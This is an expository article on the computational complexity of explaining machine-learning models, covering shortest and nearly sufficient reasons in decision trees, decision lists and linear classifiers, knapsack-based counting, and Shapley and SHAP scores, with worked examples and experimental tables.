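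The assumption is that SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, has no algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n). This is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

Wäldchen and colleagues had earlier proved the same gap for Boolean circuits, assuming only P ≠ NP. Their proof relies on it being hard to decide whether a circuit ever outputs 1. This is easy for a tree, where one only has to look for a leaf that outputs 1, so Kozachinskiy started from a different problem. Its input is a list of clauses, each of which is a group of variables and is satisfied if exactly one of them is 1. It is NP-hard to distinguish lists whose clauses can all be satisfied together from lists in which at most half can be.

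From such a list he builds a tree that can reach a share of 7/8 in the first case but only slightly less in the second. To widen this small difference, he places many independent copies of the tree below one another and accepts if enough of them accept, much as many tosses reveal a slightly biased coin. This makes the final tree quasi-polynomially large, so the proof needs the stronger assumption.

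The last step turns the difference in shares into a difference in length. Kozachinskiy adds many new features to the tree and makes it accept whenever the original tree accepts or all the new features are 1. If a good choice exists in the original tree, its features alone are enough. Otherwise, the reason has to include new features, and each one left open halves the chance that all of them are 1. With ε = 1/4, at most two can be left open.

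The method based on conflict lists finds an exact reason whose length is within a logarithmic factor of the shortest, but no comparable guarantee is possible for nearly sufficient reasons, which may fail for some completions.

### What solvers manage in practice

These results concern the worst trees, and programs called SAT solvers often handle NP-complete problems of practical size. Arenas and colleagues translated the search for a shortest exact reason into a logical formula. One set of variables records which features the reason keeps, and another records which nodes some completion can reach. The formula states that:

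- the root is reachable
- the reason keeps at most k features
- no leaf with the other answer is reachable
- from a reachable node, the instance's own branch leads to a reachable node, and so does the other branch if the feature is open

The formula's size grows only in proportion to the size of the tree plus n times k. To find the smallest k, the researchers tried a MaxSAT solver, which minimises the number of features directly, and an ordinary solver run repeatedly with increasing values of k. The ordinary solver was faster in most cases.

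They tested it on a laptop, using trees that decide whether an image of a handwritten digit shows a 1. Each image has 784 black or white pixels. The figures are averages over ten images.

| Leaves in the tree | Answer "not a 1": pixels in shortest reason | Time | Answer "a 1": pixels in shortest reason | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.17 s | 17.0 | 1.2 s |
| 300 | 4.4 | 0.33 s | 31.2 | 1.6 s |
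| 500 | 5.8 | 0.50 s | 43.6 | 2.6 s |

NP-hardness did not prevent finding the shortest reasons in trees of this size. The length of the reasons may be a bigger problem for a reader. A few pixels are enough to rule out a 1, but confirming one with the largest tree took 44 pixels on average. The tree with 500 leaves was 99.3% accurate, compared with 98.8% for the tree with 100, but its shortest reasons for the answer "a 1" were more than twice as long.

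Nearly sufficient reasons were much harder for the solver. The formula now has to count completions, which it does by adding binary numbers for all leaves with the instance's answer. This makes it so large that the researchers switched to images of 25 pixels, with trees that distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones. For a tree with 50 leaves, averages over three images were:

| Required share δ | Pixels in shortest reason | Time |
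|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 s |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 s |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 s |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 26.6 s |
| 0.95 | 7.7 | 33.1 s |
| 1 (exact) | 8.3 | 0.04 s |

Lowering δ from 1 to 0.95 shortened reasons by less than one pixel on average and took about 750 times as long, partly because exact reasons have a separate, more compact formula. Lowering it to 0.8 shortened them by three pixels out of eight. A low δ can also make a reason meaningless. For trees with 20 or 30 leaves and δ = 0.6, the shortest reason was empty, because at least 60% of all possible images got the same answer anyway.

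Solver times were also erratic. In a separate test with δ = 3/4, a tree with 15 leaves took 30 seconds and one with 16 leaves took 3 seconds.

### Which small numbers help

A problem that is hard in general may be easy when some quantity is small. *Parameterized complexity* studies which quantities have this effect. A problem is **fixed-parameter tractable** for a parameter k if some method solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, f is any function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. The function f may grow very fast, but for a fixed k the time grows only polynomially in n. A method that takes nᵏ steps does not qualify, because its exponent rises with k.

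Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, worked out which parameters help for several kinds of model. The most natural parameter is the length of the reason, since people only want short ones. A program can check every set of at most k features. With 100 features there are about 75 million sets of five, which a computer can manage, but 17 trillion sets of ten. Ordyniak and colleagues show that a fixed-parameter method is unlikely to exist, because the problem is hard for W[2], a class that researchers believe contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. Their proof encodes the search for a small hitting set in a tree.

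A more helpful parameter is the number of leaves with the rarer answer. If a tree has 1,000 accepting leaves and ten rejecting ones, this number is ten. An accepted instance then has at most ten conflict lists, and all that matters about a feature is which of them contain it. The program can go through the features one by one and record, for each of the 1,024 possible collections of lists, the fewest features needed to cover it. With 100 features, this takes about 100,000 steps.

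A rejected instance in the same tree may have up to 1,000 conflict lists, so this shortcut fails. Ordyniak and colleagues cover both cases with a general theorem. They translate the tree into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates and show that its rank-width, a measure of complexity, is at most 3 · 2ᵐ, where m is the number of leaves with the rarer answer. An existing theorem then gives a fixed-parameter method for circuits of small rank-width. For m = 10 the bound is already 3,072, and the running time depends on a further function of it, so the result shows that a method exists but does not provide a practical one.

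Requiring every path to test the features in the same order doesn't make shortest reasons easier to find. Ordyniak and colleagues found that these ordered trees behave just like other trees for all the questions and parameters they studied, and called this "rather surprising" because ordered trees are much more restricted. The five-vertex tree shows why shortest reasons stay hard to find. If each side tree also tests its features from the highest number to the lowest, every path follows the order x₅, x₄, x₃, x₂, x₁.

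The conference version, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024), also considers diagrams. An ordered tree is an ordered diagram in which no branches merge, so finding shortest reasons is also NP-hard for ordered diagrams and FBDDs, and the W[2]-hardness carries over too. Checking every set of at most k features still works, because checking a reason on an FBDD takes linear time. But the number of leaves is no longer a useful parameter, because any diagram can be reduced to one accepting leaf and one rejecting leaf, and the problem remains NP-hard. Arenas and colleagues left open whether their method for a small split number extends to FBDDs.

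*Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) gives fixed-parameter methods for finding nearly sufficient reasons too, in trees, decision lists and decision sets, using structural properties of the model as parameters.

### Decision lists and decision sets are harder

A decision set consists of rules in no particular order, all with the same answer, and a default answer for instances that match none of them. Decision sets look at least as simple as trees, and so do decision lists, in which the first matching rule gives the answer. Yet Ordyniak and colleagues found that both are harder to explain:

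| Question | Decision trees | Decision lists and decision sets |
|---|---|---|
| Find a minimal sufficient reason | P | coNP-hard |
| Find a shortest sufficient reason | NP-hard | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Find a minimum change | P | NP-hard |

The difficulty starts with the question of whether the model ever changes its answer. Consider a decision set that accepts an instance if any of these four rules matches and rejects it otherwise:

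- x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1
- x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1
- x₂ = 0
- x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0

The model accepts every instance, but a reader has to work through the cases to notice. In a read-once tree for the same function, the reader would see at a glance that every leaf has the answer 1. For decision sets with many rules, deciding whether the model accepts every instance is coNP-complete, even if no rule has more than three conditions. If a model never changes its answer, the empty set is its only minimal sufficient reason, and no change of any size can produce the other answer. A program that quickly found minimal reasons or minimum changes could therefore also be used to decide whether a model accepts every instance.

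A decision tree lists the conditions for both answers, one path at a time. A decision set lists the conditions for only one answer and gives the other to every remaining input, and it can take a long search to find out whether any such input exists. Because a decision set can be much smaller than an equivalent tree, part of the tree's advantage comes from measuring speed against the size of the model.

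All the questions in the table are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of rules, so short lists, such as the earlier hollyhock list with four rules, are still manageable. For minimum change, a simple method also works on long lists if each rule has few conditions and the change is small. The program picks a rule with the other answer and makes the flips needed to match it. If an earlier rule still matches, the program breaks the match by flipping one of that rule's conditions, trying each in turn. With at most three conditions per rule and at most four flips, this creates at most 3⁴ = 81 branches for each rule it picks, however long the list is.

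## Linear classifiers: what sorting the weights answers

Finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard for trees, but for a perceptron a program only has to sort the features and take them from the top until they guarantee the classification. The program can use the same sorted list to find the minimum change needed to flip the classification and to check whether a proposed reason is sufficient.

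Barceló and colleagues sort features by their **importance** for the instance. If the perceptron accepts the instance, a feature's importance is how far the weighted sum would fall if the feature flipped, which is its weight if the feature is 1 and minus its weight if the feature is 0. For example, a feature with weight −5 and value 0 has importance 5, because changing it to 1 would lower the sum by 5. If the perceptron rejects the instance, the signs are reversed, because only a rise in the sum could change the answer.

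A perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 6 accepts the input (1,1,1,0). The input's weighted sum is 10, a surplus of 4 over the threshold.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x₃ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x₄ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

**Minimum change.** The flips must lower the sum by more than 4. Flipping x₁ lowers it by 5, so one flip is enough. If it weren't, the program would also flip x₂ and continue down the list as long as the importance is positive.

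**Checking a reason.** In the worst completion, every open feature with positive importance flips and the others stay as they are. A set of values is therefore a sufficient reason exactly when the positive importances of the open features add up to no more than the surplus. If we keep x₁ and x₂, the open features can reduce the surplus by at most 2, so these values are a sufficient reason. Keeping x₂ and x₃ is not enough, because flipping x₁ alone would reduce the surplus by 5.

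**Shortest reason.** The program keeps features from the top of the list until changing the rest can't lower the score by more than 4. Changing the rest could lower it by up to 10 with no features kept, 5 with x₁ kept, and 2 with x₁ and x₂ kept. The shortest reasons therefore have two features. The values of x₁ and x₂ form one, and the values of x₁ and x₃ form the other, since changing the rest could then lower the score by at most 3.

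### Why taking the top features is best

Suppose a sufficient reason has k features, but not the k most important ones. Then it leaves open some feature i and keeps some feature j that is no more important than i. If we keep i instead of j, the open features can lower the sum by no more than before, so the new set is still a sufficient reason with k features. Repeating this exchange leads to the k most important features, so they form a sufficient reason whenever any k features do. The argument for minimum change is similar, because flipping a more important feature instead of a less important one lowers the sum at least as much.

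The exchange works because a feature in a linear classifier contributes the same amount whatever values the other features take. In a tree, its effect can depend on those values. For example, suppose a tree computes the rule "x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or x₃ and x₄ are both 1". For (1,1,1,1), the minimal reasons are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}. If we ranked x₂ above x₃, the exchange would turn {x₃, x₄} into {x₂, x₄}. If we ranked x₃ above x₂, it would turn {x₁, x₂} into {x₁, x₃}. Neither result is sufficient, so no ranking works for this tree, because x₂ helps only in combination with x₁.

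The exchange also relies on every feature counting equally towards the length. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, point out that finding a shortest reason looks like the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and is easy only because the features count equally. Minimum change is also affected if some flips count more than others. Finding the change with the smallest total is then still fast on a tree or an FBDD, but on a perceptron it becomes a knapsack problem, which programs can solve quickly only if the numbers are small.

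### Listing every minimal reason

Sorting n features takes time proportional to n log n, or *log-linear* time, which is a few thousand steps for a perceptron with 300 weights. Marques-Silva and colleagues use the sorted list to find one shortest reason, then list all the minimal reasons.

Their program goes down the list and decides for each feature whether to keep it or leave it open, trying "keep" first. It reports a reason as soon as the features kept so far are sufficient. It abandons a branch if the features already left open could lose more than the surplus, because no later choice can repair that. For (1,1,1,0), where the surplus is 4, the search is short:

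| Choices | Open features could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| keep x₁, keep x₂ | 2 | report x₁, x₂ |
| keep x₁, open x₂, keep x₃ | 3 | report x₁, x₃ |
| keep x₁, open x₂, open x₃ | 5 | abandon |
| open x₁ | at least 5 | abandon |

The program never has to check that a reason is minimal. The set was not sufficient before the program added the last feature, which is the least important one in the set. Removing any other feature would weaken the set at least as much, so it would also leave the set insufficient. Every branch the program enters also contains at least one reason, so it never searches a large branch without finding one. The time between one reason and the next is therefore at most log-linear, even counting the initial sort. Computer scientists call this **polynomial delay**.

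The whole list can still be very long. If all twenty-one features are 1, the rule "at least eleven of the twenty-one features are 1" has 352,716 minimal reasons, one for each choice of eleven features. It has as many minimal changes, since flipping any eleven features to 0 changes the answer. So for a perceptron, unlike a tree, a program may have to stop before it has listed all the minimal changes.

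### Naive Bayes classifiers are linear too

A naive Bayes classifier scores each class by multiplying the class's frequency by the probability of each observed feature value in that class. This assumes that features are independent within a class. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the classifier can compare two classes by checking whether the difference between their sums is above 0.

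Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that guesses whether a radio listener is young or older from which of four stations the listener likes. Only 10% of listeners are young, which contributes log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 to the sum. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4:

| Fact | Probability if young | Probability if older | Contribution | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
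| likes station 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.46 | 6.42 |
| doesn't like station 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 | 5.89 |
| likes station 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 | −2.83 | 0 |
| doesn't like station 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 2.48 |

The total is 2.53, so the classifier answers "young". The last column shows how much the total would fall if each fact were reversed, or 0 if it would rise. This number plays the same role as importance. If the facts about stations 1 and 2 are kept, reversing the others can lower the total by at most 2.48, which is just under 2.53, so these two facts are a sufficient reason. The listener's taste for station 3 counts against the answer, so it is never part of a minimal reason.

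The same method works for features with more than two values. The possible loss is the gap between the actual value's contribution and the lowest contribution any value could make. For a number with a known range, the reason can include a limit instead of an exact value, such as "income of at least 40,000" if a higher income always helps.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program with STEP, a tool that follows Shih, Choi and Darwiche's method of first translating the classifier into a decision diagram. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 public datasets and used their program to list up to a million minimal reasons for each of 94,174 instances. The program took 0.23 seconds per instance on average and never more than 12 seconds. Finding a single reason took at most a few tens of microseconds.

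STEP translated only 9 of the 37 classifiers within the limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. It ran out of memory on 19 and out of time on the other 9. The successful translations took between 1 and 4,300 seconds. Even excluding that time, STEP was 4 to 20 times slower than the sorting method at listing the reasons. The comparison is slightly artificial because STEP accepts only 0/1 features. The researchers had to split each feature with several values into separate 0/1 features and retrain the classifiers, which conflicts with the assumption that features are independent. A finished diagram also allows fast counting, which the sorted list does not.

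### Nearly sufficient reasons

Sorting also helps find reasons that hold for most completions, if the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the example with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, keeping only x₁ preserves the answer in 7/8 of completions, compared with 5/8 for keeping x₂ or x₃ alone and 3/8 for x₄. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) proves that keeping the k most important features always preserves the answer in at least as many completions as keeping any other k features.

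Such reasons can be far shorter than exact ones. One of their examples has 1,000 features, with a weight of 1,000 on the first, a weight of 1 on each of the others, and a threshold of 1,250. If every feature is 1, the shortest exact reason has 251 features. If only the first feature is held at 1, more than 99.9999% of completions still get the same answer.

It is still hard to find out how many features reach the required share, because counting completions exactly is #P-hard for perceptrons. Subercaseaux and colleagues instead estimate the shares from random completions. Sampling can't reliably tell whether a share is just above or just below the target, so their program picks the target at random from a small range around the requested one, which makes a near tie unlikely. It then finds a shortest reason for a share close to the one requested. Kozachinskiy's result rules out a comparable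 method for trees, under the assumption about SAT. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that their guarantee already requires a lot of computation for 500 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) still describes theirs as the main positive result on such reasons.

The ranking can fail when features have different probabilities. Suppose x₁ is 1 in 99% of cases, while the other three features are still evenly split. Keeping x₁ preserves the answer for 87.5% of completions, as before. Keeping x₂ now preserves it for 99.25%, because x₁ will almost certainly be 1 anyway, so the higher-ranked feature is the worse one to keep. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether a fast method exists when probabilities differ.

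### What the sorting method assumes

The method treats every combination of feature values as possible. If some combinations never occur, a reason it finds is still sufficient, but a shorter one may exist. The minimum change may also lead to an impossible applicant. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies explanations restricted to plausible inputs. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* lists the minimum-change problem for perceptrons as NP-complete when a neural network determines which inputs are plausible.

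The method also needs a single threshold. Some linear models have two and abstain when the sum falls between them, for instance to pass an unclear case to a doctor. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) shows that sorting still finds a shortest reason when such a model gives a definite answer. To explain an abstention, a reason must keep the sum between the two thresholds. With 0/1 features this is still easy, because each feature can move the sum in only one direction, so a program can sort the two groups separately. But a numerical feature such as income may move the sum either up or down. One feature may then be best at preventing a rise and another at preventing a fall, so no single ranking works. Fernandes and Rocha use integer programming for these cases. Their formulation is NP-hard, but in tests on ten public datasets it was faster than an earlier method that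 did not guarantee the shortest reason.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) use Subset Sum to prove, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, that combining just two perceptrons makes even checking a reason hard. For example, if both perceptrons must accept an instance, one can require a sum of at least 1,000 and the other a sum of at most 1,000. The pair then accepts an instance only if the weights it selects add up to exactly 1,000, and sorting the weights doesn't reveal whether any selection does.

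### Reading a single weight

The largest weights in a linear classifier do not reliably identify the features that matter most, even within the model, although people often read them this way without using any program. A small weight may have no effect on any answer, and the size of a large one may depend on how someone prepared the data.

Suppose a bank's data contain x₁ twice, perhaps as two yes/no features, one for monthly income and one for yearly income, that always agree. Training could split the weight of 5 into two weights of 2.5. The model would treat every real applicant as before, but x₂, with its weight of 3, would come first in the ranking. For the applicant originally recorded as (1,1,1,0), the shortest reason would grow from two features to three. The minimum change would grow from one flip to two, x₂ and one of the copies. Those flips would describe someone whose monthly and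 yearly incomes disagree.

A feature can also receive a large weight because it is correlated with another feature, even if it is unrelated to what the model predicts. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example in which the first feature is a signal plus a disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly, so the second feature's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second feature contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*.

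Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age. If the model subtracts half the patient's age from the blood pressure and flags results of 120 or more, it flags a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 but clears a 62-year-old with the same blood pressure. This correctly describes the model, but a reader who concluded from it that older people are less likely to have the disease would be wrong.

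The same problem affects checks for discrimination. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a medical marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, so a model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. An auditor who saw a large weight on sex might suspect bias, although the weight removes a difference between the sexes that has nothing to do with the disease. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. One remedy they describe, called Pattern, relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the blood pressure example, the corrected result doesn't vary with age, so age would get a score of zero. But Pattern needs data as well as the weights, so someone who has only the model can't use it.

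## Counting and Shapley values: easy for trees, hard for linear classifiers

In one pass from the leaves, a program can count the completions that a tree or an FBDD accepts. Barceló and colleagues proved that this counting problem is #P-complete for perceptrons. Sorting a perceptron's weights shows how bad the worst completion can be, but doesn't give the count.

### Counting as a knapsack problem

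The proof uses the classic problem of counting the selections of items that fit into a knapsack, given the items' weights and the knapsack's capacity. Counting the instances accepted by the perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 6 is such a problem. The weights add up to 11, so the perceptron accepts an instance exactly when the features with value 0 have a total weight of at most 5. The accepted instances therefore correspond to the selections that fit into a knapsack of capacity 5. Any other knapsack can be turned into a perceptron in the same way, so a fast counting program for perceptrons would solve every knapsack counting problem quickly.

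Nobody expects such a program, because it could be used to solve Subset Sum, an NP-complete problem. If it counted the selections that weigh at most 1,000 and those that weigh at most 999, the difference would be the number that weigh exactly 1,000.

For small whole-number weights, though, there is a simple method called dynamic programming. The program adds the features one at a time and records how many instances have each weighted sum:

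| Features added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ (weight 5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ (weight 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ (weight 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ (weight 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

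A new feature either has the value 0 and leaves the sum unchanged, or has the value 1 and raises the sum by its weight, w. Each entry is therefore the sum of two entries in the row above, the one directly above it and the one w columns to the left of that. In the last row, the entries for sums from 6 to 11 add up to 8, so the perceptron accepts 8 of the 16 instances.

The table is an ordered decision diagram, with one node for each sum that can occur after each feature. It stays small as long as the weights do. For 300 weights of at most 100, it has about nine million entries, which a computer can easily handle. But if every weight gets 30 more binary digits, the written-out perceptron grows by only 9,000 digits while the table becomes a billion times wider. Barceló and colleagues therefore call the method *pseudo-polynomial*, because its running time is polynomial in the size of the weights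 but not in the number of digits needed to write them. For neural networks with several layers, counting stays #P-complete even when the weights are small.

### Approximate counts

An auditor rarely needs the exact count, and a good approximation is much easier to compute. Barceló and colleagues point out that perceptrons have a *fully polynomial approximation scheme*. The user picks a relative error ε, and the program returns a number within that error of the true count. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε. With ε = 1% and a true count of one million, the result lies between 990,000 and 1,010,000. Multilayer networks have no such scheme under standard assumptions.

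A relative guarantee is stronger than what plain sampling gives. If a model accepts one instance in a billion, a thousand random instances will almost certainly contain no accepted one. Sampling then gives an estimate of zero, which is close to the true share but useless as a count because its relative error is 100%.

*A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) gets this guarantee without randomness. Its table lists the smallest capacity that allows a given number of selections, rather than the number of selections for each capacity. The table doesn't need an entry for every possible number. Steps of 1% cover the range from 1 to 2³⁰⁰ with about 21,000 entries, however large the weights are, although the steps have to be finer in practice because the errors build up as features are added. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack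 and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (2010) is closer to the diagrams discussed earlier. It approximates the knapsack by a narrow read-once branching program, which is another name for an FBDD, and counts the solutions of that program.

A third approach, due to Martin Dyer, rounds the weights until the ordinary table is small, counts the rounded solutions, and then samples some of them to estimate what share also satisfies the original limit. Sampling works because this share can't be tiny. With suitable rounding, any rounded solution that exceeds the original limit can be made to fit by removing one item, so a knapsack with 300 items has at most 301 times as many rounded solutions as real ones.

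These schemes are still getting faster. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) reduces the time for n items to about n^2.4/ε^1.4, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised method that takes close to n + 1/ε time, which for moderate accuracy is about the time needed to read the weights. The method succeeds with probability at least 2/3, and a user can raise this by running it several times and taking the median. Chen, Ma and colleagues planned the proof themselves and credit an AI model, GPT Astra Ultra, with the technical details.

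So it matters little that counting is hard for perceptrons if someone only wants to know roughly what share of applicants a model accepts. It matters more when the answer depends on a small difference between two large counts, as in the Subset Sum example, or on an average of such differences, as with Shapley values.

### Shapley values as voting power

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way of dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a model, we treat the features of an instance as the players and give every set S of features a value v(S). The features then arrive one at a time in random order. The **Shapley value** of a feature is the average change in value when it arrives:

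φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i.

The result depends on how we define v(S). The simplest choice keeps the values of the features in S and sets the others to 0. For the instance (1,1,1,1) and the perceptron above, v(S) is 1 if the weights of the features in S add up to at least 6, and 0 otherwise. In each of the 24 possible orders of adding the features, exactly one feature raises the sum to the threshold.

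| Feature | Weight | When it is decisive | Orders | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | second or third | 12 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 3 | second after x₁, or third after x₃ and x₄ | 4 | 1/6 |
| x₃ | 2 | second after x₁, or third after x₂ and x₄ | 4 | 1/6 |
| x₄ | 1 | second after x₁, or third after x₂ and x₃ | 4 | 1/6 |

The three features with weights 3, 2 and 1 have the same effect on the output. The perceptron accepts if x₁ and at least one other feature are 1, or if the other three features are all 1. Weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 3 would give the same outputs.

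Political scientists know this number as the *Shapley–Shubik power index*, which measures how much influence a voter has when votes carry different weights. A famous case is the Council of the European Economic Community before 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Luxembourg's index was therefore zero.

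Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, call such a voter a *dummy* and recall that deciding whether a voter is a dummy is coNP-complete. They use this to prove that Shapley values are hard to compute for certain neural networks. The result applies more directly to a perceptron with positive weights, because its voting values are the power indices. A feature's value is zero exactly when the feature is a dummy, so a fast program for computing these values would also detect dummies. A reader can therefore see every weight in such a model and still be unable to determine in reasonable time whether one of them ever affects an answer.

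### SHAP scores and weighted counts

Treating absent features as 0 is rather arbitrary, since a 0 is also a fact about an applicant. The **SHAP score**, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, instead defines the value of a set of features as the model's average output when those features keep their values and the rest are random. If features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, this average is the share of completions that the model accepts. For the same perceptron and instance, the scores are 1/4 for x₁ and 1/12 for each of the others.

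These scores add up to 1/2, which is the model's answer for this instance (1) minus its average answer over all instances (1/2). For every model, the scores add up to this difference, so anyone who has all the scores can work out how many instances the model accepts. Computing SHAP scores is therefore at least as hard as counting these instances, so it is #P-hard for perceptrons.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved the converse for independent features. A program that can compute a model's average answer for any feature probabilities can also be used to compute the model's SHAP scores. The SHAP formula sums over exponentially many sets of features, but the proof groups these sets by size and recovers the total for each size from a few averages.

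For example, once x₁ is 1, the perceptron accepts if at least one of the other three features is 1. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to keep each of these three features at 1 or redraw it as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each feature ends up as 1 with probability 3/4, so the model accepts with probability 1 − (1/4)³ = 63/64. All eight sets of kept features are equally likely, so the shares of inputs accepted for each set add up to 8 × 63/64 = 7.875. A direct count gives the same total, since the share is 7/8 with nothing kept and 1 for each of the other seven sets. A biased coin gives a different equation for the same four unknowns, which are the total shares for sets of size 0, 1, 2 and 3. Four coins with different probabilities of keeping a feature are enough to find all four totals.

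For a tree or an FBDD, weighted averages take one pass, so SHAP scores take polynomial time. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, give a more direct algorithm, which stores a short list at each node instead of a single share. The list gives, for each number k, the total share accepted over all ways of keeping k of the features still to come. The lists for the earlier two-of-three diagram and the instance (1,1,1) are:

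| Node | Keep none | Keep one | Keep two |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (tests x₃) | 1/2 | 1 | |
| B (tests x₂, after x₁ = 0) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| C (tests x₂, after x₁ = 1) | 3/4 | 2 | 1 |

If a set keeps the feature tested at a node, the program follows the instance's branch; otherwise it averages the two branches, as in ordinary counting. At C, keeping only x₃ and keeping only x₂ each give a share of 1, so the entry is 2. Where a branch skips a feature, the program must still account for sets that keep it.

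The score of x₁ comes from the difference between the lists at C and B, which is 1/2, 1 and 0. With three features, the Shapley formula gives these differences the weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, for a total of 1/3. Half of the random completions already have x₁ = 1, so fixing it at 1 makes only half of this difference, and the score is 1/6. Symmetry gives the same result, since the three features play the same part and their scores must add up to 1/2. For a feature deeper in the diagram, the program sets the feature to 1 and then to 0 everywhere, and compares the lists at the root.

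The algorithm works on all deterministic and decomposable circuits, the general format from knowledge compilation that includes FBDDs. It adds the lists at each "or" and multiplies them like polynomials at each "and". The number of arithmetic steps grows with the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features. Arenas and colleagues also show that both properties are necessary, because computing the scores becomes #P-hard if either is missing.

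They illustrate Shapley values with a classifier for conference papers. It accepts a paper that follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or combines a new framework with nice applications. One accepted paper has everything except the deep result. Following the guidelines gets a score of 23/64, the framework and the applications get 15/64 each, and the missing result gets −9/64. A negative score means the feature's value made acceptance less likely on average.

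A good approximation of the count does not always lead to a good approximation of the scores. Arenas and colleagues prove this for formulas made of alternative conditions joined by "or". Programs can efficiently approximate the number of solutions of such a formula, but under standard assumptions they can't efficiently approximate its SHAP scores, even if each alternative has at most two features and no negations. Finding out which of two features has the higher score is also hard.

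### Explaining the sum or the answer

The difficulty with perceptrons comes entirely from the threshold. If we explain the weighted sum instead of the answer, each feature contributes the same amount in every order, and its SHAP score is just

weight × (value − average value)

For (1,1,1,1) with evenly split features, the scores are 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. They are proportional to the weights and easy to calculate by hand, but they explain the weighted sum rather than the decision. They rank x₂ well above x₄, although swapping the values of these two features never changes the decision. A bank that uses the sum to set an interest rate should explain the sum. If it only approves or refuses applications, these scores can mislead an applicant about which facts mattered.

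Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing SHAP scores for the predicted probability of logistic regression is #P-hard, even when all features are independent and evenly split. They found this surprising for one of the simplest and most widely used models. The problem is hard because multiplying all the weights by a large number makes the curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability very steep. The curve then behaves almost like a threshold, and its average reveals how many inputs pass that threshold. SHAP scores for the log-odds are trivial to compute, since the log-odds are just a weighted sum of the features.

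### When features depend on each other

The fast methods for trees assumed independent features. Without independence, it matters how the missing values are filled in, and researchers use at least three versions:

- **Baseline SHAP** takes them from one fixed reference case, as in the voting example.
- **Interventional SHAP** takes them from a random case, whether or not it resembles the instance in the features that are kept.
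- **Conditional SHAP** takes them only from cases that share the kept values.

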